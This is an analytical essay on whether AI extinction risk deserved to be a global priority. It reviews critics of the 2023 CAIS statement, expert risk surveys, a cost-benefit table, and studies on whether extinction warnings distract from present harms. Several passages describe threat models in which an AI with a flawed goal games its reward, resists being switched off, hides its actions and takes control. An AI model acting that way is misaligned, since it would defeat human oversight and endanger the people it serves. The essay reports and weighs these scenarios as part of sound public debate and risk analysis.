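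Perplexity avoids the main weakness of FLI's threshold. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, a limit on computation no longer covers the new model, but a limit on perplexity still does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by a member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A developer can also forecast the loss before an expensive training run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and so tell whether the model will cross the limit.

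Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw several drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model only after the first stage of training, when the model has learned to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as an assistant, and loss does not measure these abilities.

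In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose developers publish their parameters. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a scale that combines many tests still rose about half as fast over time as the scores of the best models overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov is not sure of, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. This partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 argument that much of the improvement no longer came from building bigger models.

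Testing what finished models can do would capture both stages of training. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

It also matters who may change the limits. OpenAI's proposed limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people themselves become more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that rises only when a developer has proved its safeguards is still a limit, but the criticism is fair if companies decide for themselves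 when the proof is good enough.

Kaplan's figures show how little the talk of pacing had slowed Anthropic by then. His charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 noted that the last was a marked improvement on the best model Anthropic had on sale. Anthropic trained that model after Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace". This did not break the company's word, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean an end to training.

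## Should the risk of extinction have been a global priority?

On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) disputed it in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that a future AI system might "go rogue and wipe out humanity", and that the year's progress had perhaps made this more likely, but they were "not convinced that mitigating this risk is a global priority". Seth Lazar is a philosopher. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, the teaching and research group that published the essay. Arvind Narayanan is the Princeton computer scientist who had accused the Future of Life Institute (FLI) of exaggeration in March.

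### Important but not urgent

Lazar and colleagues write that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. They grant that extinction would be terrible, but they think other risks from AI are as important. Their main objection is about urgency. In May 2023 the world was still in a pandemic, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change, which CAIS had not mentioned, had very likely begun. They did not think extinction from AI was as urgent.

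This objection is to the CAIS statement itself, regardless of who signed it. If a global priority has to be urgent and the risk of extinction from AI is not urgent, the statement is false.

"Urgent" can mean that the harm will come soon or that people have to act soon. If a town expects the sea to flood it in thirty years and needs twenty-five years to build a wall, it has to decide within five years. Lazar and colleagues argue mainly that the harm is not close. The Center for AI Safety was more concerned with the time needed to prepare. In its press release, Dan Hendrycks said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place" for AI.

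To answer Hendrycks, a critic has to show that preparation can wait. Lazar and colleagues began to make that case when they said that runaway AI would require a significant scientific advance that nobody can anticipate. It is hard to prepare for a danger without knowing what form it will take. Yet they also wanted institutions that would reduce present harms and be ready for new ones, and they called for "concrete steps where we can" to anticipate risks that had not yet appeared, which CAIS could also have endorsed. The two sides disagreed less about whether to prepare than about how much to prepare and whether to emphasize extinction.

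### Does "from AI" leave out people?

Lazar and colleagues also objected to the words "from AI". They found the phrase ambiguous but thought it "implies an autonomous rogue agent", and so ignores people who use AI carelessly or maliciously. They argued that a "rogue human" with an AI's help would be far more likely to do whatever a rogue machine might do, and would do it much earlier. They were objecting to what they took the phrase to imply, since CAIS did not say who or what would cause the extinction.

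CAIS's own publications give conflicting evidence on whether the extinction risk included malicious use of AI. In the press release, Hendrycks listed malicious use among "immediate AI risks", separately from the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. Readers of that passage would reasonably conclude that the statement was about rogue machines. But in June, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) put malicious use first among the four sources of catastrophe in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, ahead of competitive races, accidents inside organisations and rogue AI. They thought an engineered pandemic, released by people with an AI's help, could threaten humanity's existence.

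Lazar and colleagues wrote before the paper existed, but they could have looked at CAIS's website, which already listed "weaponisation" among eight broad risks. The computer scientist Nello Cristianini pointed this out that week in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. Their criticism is therefore fair to the wording of the statement but not to what its organisers believed.

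It also works against Lazar and colleagues' own conclusion. If people with AI could cause the same harm sooner than a rogue machine could, then extinction from AI, in the broad sense, is more likely and closer than it would be if only machines were dangerous, which would make it more urgent. They avoid this result only by holding CAIS to the narrow reading.

Their claim about rogue humans is also less certain for extinction than for other harms. Plenty of people want to steal, spy or win a war, but very few want everyone dead, themselves included. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one group that did, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. A machine with a badly chosen goal would not need that motive, since it might kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goal.

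### Should the signatories have shut down?

The essay then argues that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should close their data centres at once and "hand everything over to national governments". Researchers should stop trying to make these systems safe and call for their elimination. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, as Lazar and colleagues suspected most did, they should put more urgent harms first, such as growing inequality and the loss of freedom to power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies.

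The demand to shut down accuses executives of not acting on what they signed, so it is an objection to the speaker. Cal Newport made the same accusation in 2026. In the essay, the demand also supports the claim about urgency, because people who keep working presumably don't expect AI to kill them soon.

The usual defence is that a laboratory that stops alone leaves its rivals running. That defence was weaker than usual in May 2023, because so many of the rivals had signed the same statement. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories includes the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Inflection AI and Stability AI, and the chief technology officer of Microsoft. Meta's leaders were the most conspicuous absentees. If the signatories' companies had all stopped together, they would have left few strong competitors in the West. But each would have had to trust the others to stop, and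 none could make commitments for China. Governments could have dealt with part of that problem, since they can force an unwilling company to stop.

The choice also leaves out people who are unsure. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent within five years and 10 per cent within fifty does not quite believe that the danger is near or that it is distant. That person might sensibly ask for research and inspections without demanding that every data centre close immediately.

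In 2026 the companies relied on the argument about rivals. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise cited "intense competitive pressure". The US government gave much the same reason for not acting. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), its answer in September was "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." So a person can sincerely fear a catastrophe and carry on. But a company that will stop only when every rival stops may never have to stop, so the argument doesn't settle whether carrying on is right.

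Earlier in the essay, Lazar and colleagues warned against "Prometheans", named after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, who want to profit from bringing fire and also to "be trusted as the firefighters". This is again an objection to the speaker. The essay also objects that a focus on rogue AI might strengthen the companies by producing rules that suit them. Neither objection bears on how much extinction matters. Someone can agree with the CAIS sentence without trusting the companies, and a reader who feared extinction would have an excellent reason to want somebody else in charge of preventing it.

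### A reply on LessWrong

Soon afterwards, a technologist spending a sabbatical on existential risk posted a reply on the forum LessWrong to four of the essay's points.

On importance, it argued that extinction belongs in a higher category than inequality or a concentration of power because humanity can recover from those but not from extinction. This reasoning ignores probability, so it implies that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would matter more than a famine that was certain to happen. Some lesser harms are also irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and an extreme enough concentration of power could be one.

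To show that the risk was urgent, the reply cited predictions of when AGI would arrive. Demis Hassabis expected it within a decade, Geoffrey Hinton within twenty years, and Sam Altman in the first half of the century. These predictions are about AGI, not extinction, and they fit the essay's guess that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off". The reply's better argument was that a very hard problem needs an early start, as in the example of the town with the sea wall. But the only support it gave was that people who had studied the problem closely considered it immensely hard. Lazar and colleagues had doubted that anyone could foresee the advance that would make AI dangerous, and the reply did not explain what useful work could begin before that advance.

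The technologist responded to the idea of shutting down by pointing to the prisoner's dilemma and proposing a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a reasonable answer for a single company, but it doesn't account for the number of rival companies whose leaders had signed, or for the essay's own suggestion that governments should take over.

The reply is weakest on motives. It took the passage about Prometheans to mean that people had signed for profit and power, and it offered evidence that they were sincere: Hinton had given up a lucrative job at Google, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on the subject long before he had a product to sell. But Lazar and colleagues had not said why anyone signed. They were worried about incentives, and the reply refuted a charge of bad faith instead. People can object to a judge hearing a case against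 a company she owns shares in without accusing her of taking bribes. The reply also used Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as examples, although Lazar and colleagues had warned about industry leaders. Critics of the two 2023 texts sometimes made the same mistake of objecting to things that had not been said.

### "I don't understand how"

Other critics complained that nobody had explained how AI would kill everyone. Andrew Ng, who had earlier called a voluntary pause unrealistic, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he did not understand how AI "can lead to human extinction". He also wrote that he greatly respected some of the signatories, felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, and would talk to people who might be able to explain how. His letter shows that the route to extinction was not obvious to a leading expert, but it gives little reason to think that no route exists.

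Cristianini thought the burden of proof lay with the signatories, who had given "no tangible scenario". "Extinction is a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations," he wrote. Of the eight risks on the CAIS site, he could see only weaponisation leading to extinction, and he pointed out that chemical weapons, apparently CAIS's main example, are already banned. A ban would not have stopped the Aum Shinrikyo cult, however.

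A single sentence cannot also explain the reasons for its claim. If two hundred cardiologists sign a sentence urging people to stop smoking, nobody expects it to include the physiology, but readers who want the physiology should be able to find it. The organisers of a short statement should publish their reasons, and the signatories should assure readers that they hold the view for reasons of that kind.

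CAIS met this obligation late. Reasons were already in print, in books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, both of which FLI had cited, but CAIS's preamble does not direct readers to them. The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the text, that they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming eccentric. Famous names serve that purpose better than arguments. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 11* later presented the June overview as its answer to "why exactly is AI such a risk?" Publishing the overview with the statement would have answered Cristianini's objection, and perhaps Ng's.

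The overview describes two mechanisms, one involving people and the other machines. In the first, an AI helps someone make a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and report that the cost of synthesising genes halves about every fifteen months. They argue that AI assistants could give many times more people the skill, and that the risk would rise in proportion. They also describe the drug-design model that FLI mentioned in its FAQ. After researchers changed it to reward toxicity, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours.

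The risk of a pandemic is not simply proportional to the number of people able to start one. Almost none of the 30,000 with that ability have tried, so how many people want to start one matters as much as how many can. The historical cases also fell well short of extinction. Even the Black Death, the deadliest plague the overview mentions, left most of humanity alive. The pandemic argument therefore supports a warning of catastrophe better than one of extinction.

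The argument that AI itself could cause human extinction starts from the difficulty of telling a computer what one wants. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the example of an agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game. It learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. According to this argument, a much more capable system with a faulty goal would seek more resources and try to prevent people from switching it off, because both would help it reach almost any goal. It might hide what it was doing until people could no longer stop it.

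This explains why a machine might come into conflict with people, but not how it would kill all of them. Defenders sometimes reply that a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win a chess game without predicting the moves. The beginner can do so because grandmasters have won thousands of games, but there is no such record for machines against humanity.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, went further than Ng and Cristianini, arguing that the scenario is very unlikely. They wrote that one species kills off another by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or altering the environment. They argued that AI does none of these to humans at present. People supply its electricity and chips, it cannot hunt anyone unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction, and people control its effect on the climate.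 AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories were all automated, and each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Until that automation was complete, a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humans because it would need them, much as humans need the plants that produce their oxygen.

This is the most useful version of the objection because it shows which parts of the story a defender needs to support, but it has two gaps. First, a machine's dependence on people protects them only if the machine understands that dependence and cares about its own future. It offers no protection from a person who orders a pathogen, although Richards and colleagues accept that misuse of AI could cause massive death. Second, a checkpoint helps only if people stop there. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies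 and armies handing one task after another to AI because their competitors are doing so, and each step might look sensible at the time.

More than three years later, journalists still had to explain the basics. After Evan Hubinger's warning in September 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) set out the feared scenarios for Axios readers.

### What experts thought the odds were

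The best-known estimate of the risk comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. These figures are not for extinction alone, because the question also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey's framing. The survey's leader replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underestimated the method's robustness because of misunderstandings.

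Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who gives them. When researchers put an adapted version of the question to the audience of a public event at Harvard before it began, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a 2025 forecasting survey that attracted many people similar to those in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known individuals, ranging from under 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

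*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many machine learning experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. That may partly explain why they are calm about the risk. But people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, so familiarity with the subject does not show who is right.

Another approach is to ask people who have proved good at forecasting. In a 2022 tournament, "superforecasters", who had predicted world events unusually well, put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while AI experts put it at 3 per cent. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and that few people changed their minds. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an estimate close to the experts'. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*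 (2025), in March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes at 5 per cent, of which AI contributed about 3 points.

The most detailed recent figures are from a panel that answered questions in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

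| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress (AI matches or surpasses the best people) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts also compared AI with other dangers, so the survey directly tests whether AI belongs "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, as the CAIS statement says. They attribute about two-thirds of the century's risk of such a catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Both shares are large enough to justify the comparison. The categories overlap, however, because some of the forecasters thought AI was becoming involved in every other route to disaster.

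The same panel's forecasts also give some support to Lazar and colleagues. Its median expert saw a 62 per cent chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, and less often deliberate weaponisation. So they think lesser harms are far more likely than global ones, although they worry about mistakes as much as malice.

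In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London put a different question to more than 4,000 people who work on AI. They asked "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's article on the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which suggests that extinction was not the usual answer. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9 per cent saw more risks, though the answers date from the summer of 2024.

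These results are compatible with a median estimate of 5 per cent, because someone who gives extinction a one-in-twenty chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The London survey is good evidence against the idea that most AI researchers are very worried about extinction. It is weaker evidence against the CAIS statement, which describes reducing the risk of extinction as only one priority among others. Opinion may also have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development.

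### Putting numbers on a priority

A probability alone does not make a priority. One also needs to know how many people the disaster would kill, when, and how much anyone can do about it. A rough way to combine most of these is:

expected lives saved = p × N × r

Here p is the probability of the disaster if nobody makes an extra effort, N is the number of people it would kill, and r is the share of the risk that the effort removes.

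Suppose a sum of money would save 1,000 lives a year for 50 years, or 50,000 in all, if spent on a harm that is already happening. If spent on preventing AI catastrophe, the same sum would remove either a thousandth or a hundredth of the risk. These amounts are invented, but the probabilities below are those just given. N is 800 million for the 2026 panel, which is roughly a tenth of the people now alive and the minimum its question allows, and 8 billion for the others.

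| Estimate | p | Lives saved if r is a thousandth | Lives saved if r is a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (upper limit) | 0.01% | 800 | 8,000 |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | 2% | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 30,400 | 304,000 |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 10% | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Tournament's AI experts | 3% | 240,000 | 2,400,000 |

Present harm comes first in both columns if LeCun is right, and extinction comes first in both if the tournament's AI experts are right. With the superforecasters' estimate or the panel's slow-progress forecast, the order depends on whether the money removes a thousandth or a hundredth of the risk. None of these surveys included a question about that share, r, which is often called tractability. It can matter as much as the probability of extinction, which is what people usually argue about.

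Each side filled in the formula differently. Lazar and colleagues thought people could already reduce present harms but doubted that anyone could do much about a machine that depends on an unknown discovery, so they gave r a low value for extinction. Hendrycks pointed to the world's success in reducing the risk of nuclear war, which implies a higher value of r. The reply on LessWrong treated extinction as so bad that the other inputs hardly mattered.

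Richards and colleagues compared that last kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If N is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite result, and the calculation stops being useful. They are right, and the criticism applies to the LessWrong reply but not to the table, which counts only people alive today. A longtermist would add future generations and get much larger numbers, but even without them, the expected harm from extinction exceeds the present harm in several of the table's cases.

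They also pointed out that the world spends relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes. But an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens perhaps once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in the next century is about one in a million. The AI researchers' median of 5 per cent is 50,000 times higher, so the comparison will persuade only someone who already thinks the risk from AI is tiny.

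Timing can reverse the order too. Many governments give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 50,000 lives saved steadily over 50 years count as about 26,000. If the AI catastrophe came 50 years from now, the 80,000 lives in the panel's rapid-progress row would count as only about 18,000. Many philosophers reject discounting lives because they think a death is just as bad if it happens later.

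Waiting might make the money more effective, since researchers will know more about the systems they are trying to control. If the same money would remove twice as much of the risk in ten years, it is better to wait, provided there is more than an even chance that anyone can still act by then. Some prominent researchers doubt that the chance is that high, and have warned that the "window for action may close" if AI begins to improve itself (Olson, 2026).

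The formula leaves out a good deal. Wrongful arrest and discrimination do not convert neatly into lives, and a person may think that a society should first stop the injustices it is committing. Richards and colleagues also ask, sensibly, about *extra* funding. The first hundred people who work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the next hundred, so both kinds of risk can deserve more money at once. (Whether talk of extinction takes attention from other work is a separate question.)

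With these limits, the CAIS statement was defensible in 2023. Supporting it required only believing that the risk was a few per cent and that people could remove a small part of it. The numbers do not show that preventing extinction should take priority over addressing the harms AI already causes, but CAIS had not claimed that it should. Lazar and colleagues could reasonably reject the statement because they thought the danger was less likely to come soon and were less hopeful that such early work could prevent it.

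### Was it still distant in 2026?

The case for dealing with the risk of extinction later depends on having enough time. Brookings restated this case in July 2025, while accepting that the danger was real and that developers would eventually have to deal with it. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a normal human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time. It also recalled a remark attributed to Ng in 2015, that worrying about the danger was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

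That premise, that there was no evidence, held for little more than a year. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two, and that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Salvaggio is sceptical because Anthropic commissioned the report, withheld the evidence that METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to want more evidence, but METR's estimate is still some evidence.

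Experts' dates for AGI may also be too late. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AI could outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100, and the median answers on timing imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. But the same experts expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

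Some people now think the danger is very close. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that in September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term". By November, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz also notes that many people disagree. Christiano's call for a pause is close to what Lazar and colleagues had said a person with such a belief ought to conclude. An executive who shares his estimate can no longer answer their essay by saying that the danger is far off, only with the argument about rivals.

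## Did warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

When the pause letter appeared, Sarah Myers West objected that it "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". West was the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI affects society. She was concerned that Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market, that many creative workers might lose their jobs, and that companies were overselling their products, which the Federal Trade Commission had warned them about the month before.

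Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made the same charge against the extinction statement in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Its print title was "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They wrote that research reports from corporate labs "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Nature's editors went further in June 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial.

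The claim that warnings about extinction distracted from present harms is about the warnings' effects, so arguments about superintelligence cannot settle it. Most people who made the claim in 2023 offered no evidence. Richards and colleagues at least suggested how distraction might work: people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

The claim that extinction warnings distracted from present harms covers at least four predictions. The warnings might lead the public to worry less about present harms, journalists to cover them less, lawmakers to do less about them, or money and researchers to move elsewhere. Evidence for or against one prediction is weak evidence about the others. For example, voters may still worry about biased software even if the only official who could regulate it spends the year on runaway AI.

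### "Yes/and"

When Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement, he answered the charge that such warnings distract from present harms. He called systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation important and urgent risks, and wrote that societies "can manage multiple risks at once".

Others gave the same answer that year. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that the danger of a catastrophe is no reason to stop talking about present harms. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote, added that present and emerging risks often have similar mechanisms and solutions. For example, an inspector who can examine a company's model for dangerous abilities could also examine it for discrimination.

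These replies show that a society can deal with both kinds of risk, but not that any society did. Finding that out would require checking what was done about present harms.

The answer also depends on whether one counts the number of articles or their share of coverage. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles on AI in one year, 20 of them about present harms. The next year it prints 400, with 60 about present harms and 40 about extinction. The number about present harms has tripled, but their share has fallen from 20 to 15 per cent. A critic of the warnings could cite the share and a defender the number, but to measure the warnings' effect, one needs to know how many articles about present harms the newspaper would have printed without them. If it would have printed 80, the warnings displaced 20, even though the number printed tripled.

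Interest in AI grew enormously after ChatGPT, so comparing attention to present harms before and after the warnings is nearly useless for measuring their effect. An experiment avoids this problem because the people who do not receive a warning show what would have happened without it.

### What happens to people who read about extinction?

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from the online survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

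Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

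Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the studies, Hoes and Gilardi asked about capability (whether AI could cause a given outcome), likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how much it would matter). The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
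|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

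Only one of the rows about immediate risks contains negative numbers. If extinction stories distracted people from present harms, the other rows should contain them too. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

The exception in Study 2 deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce it. The range of effects compatible with Study 3, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

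The gap between the two studies is larger than chance would usually produce, and they differed in method and sample. Participants in Study 3 rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and all those in Study 3 were American, so the dip might be real in Britain, where Hoes and Gilardi did not repeat the test.

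Defenders of the warnings have also claimed too much. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the finding "rather definitive" and adds that information about existential risk seems to "clearly increase" concern about immediate risk. Only the Study 1 result supports an increase after the correction. Most of the later estimates are also positive, but they are too uncertain to justify "clearly".

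The experiments have broader limits. Participants read a handful of headlines once, while people outside the experiment heard such warnings for years. The headlines also moved belief in existential risk by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and so small a shift might have only small effects on concern about present harms. More importantly, participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas people who spend time on one have less for the other. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks or support a petition for responsible AI, which would come closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

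Still, this is the best evidence on any part of the distraction claim, and it contradicts the prediction that hearing about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. It tests only public concern, not the other three predictions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the title, concluding that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

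### Searches and followers

In 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for real-world evidence of distraction. He described himself as closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics, and complained that both sides were asserting an empirical claim without checking it. He examined five indicators: policy, internet searches, social media followers, funding and a comparison with environmentalism. He thought each was weak alone but that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim.

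He compared Google search data from before, during and after spring 2023, when the two texts appeared. Interest in the critics, their organisations, algorithmic bias and AI ethics mostly held steady or grew. He then tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for Bender rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

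Grunewald named copyright as the possible exception, but it is a poor measure because people look up copyright for all sorts of reasons. His table shows another exception. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1, with an uncertainty range (a fall of 0.02 to 0.24) that excludes zero. That fall is tiny, and he admitted that the model behind all these numbers is too simple, because something he left out could affect both kinds of search. The figures are therefore weak evidence for either side.

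Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, all abruptly gained Twitter followers at about the time the warnings became prominent. That counts against the idea that the warnings drowned out their critics. However, journalists had been quoting the three as opponents of the warnings, so some of the new followers may have been interested mainly in the dispute and may not have learned anything about present harms such as wage theft.

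Grunewald examined a common retort, that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from the loss of birds. He thought this was a weak comparison because most people who care about the present effects of climate change also care about its worst future effects, so they have little reason to complain, whereas in AI many people care about present harms and dismiss the speculative ones. He also noted that air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and might have deserved some of the attention that went to the climate. He concluded that one has to look at the details of each case.

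### Does fear of extinction move anyone to act?

Distraction would be less of a worry if warnings about extinction had little influence on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think these warnings don't work. Their conclusion is more credible because they had reason to hope that the warnings would work. The whole team takes the risk of extinction seriously, and Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI.

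A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important.

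Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, ranking last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract's description of existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is therefore too broad.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician, but they measured which ones people picked in a survey. A message that people pick may not lead them to act. In the study's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey scores are also relative, so they show that extinction was less compelling than unemployment but not whether it would have moved anybody on its own.

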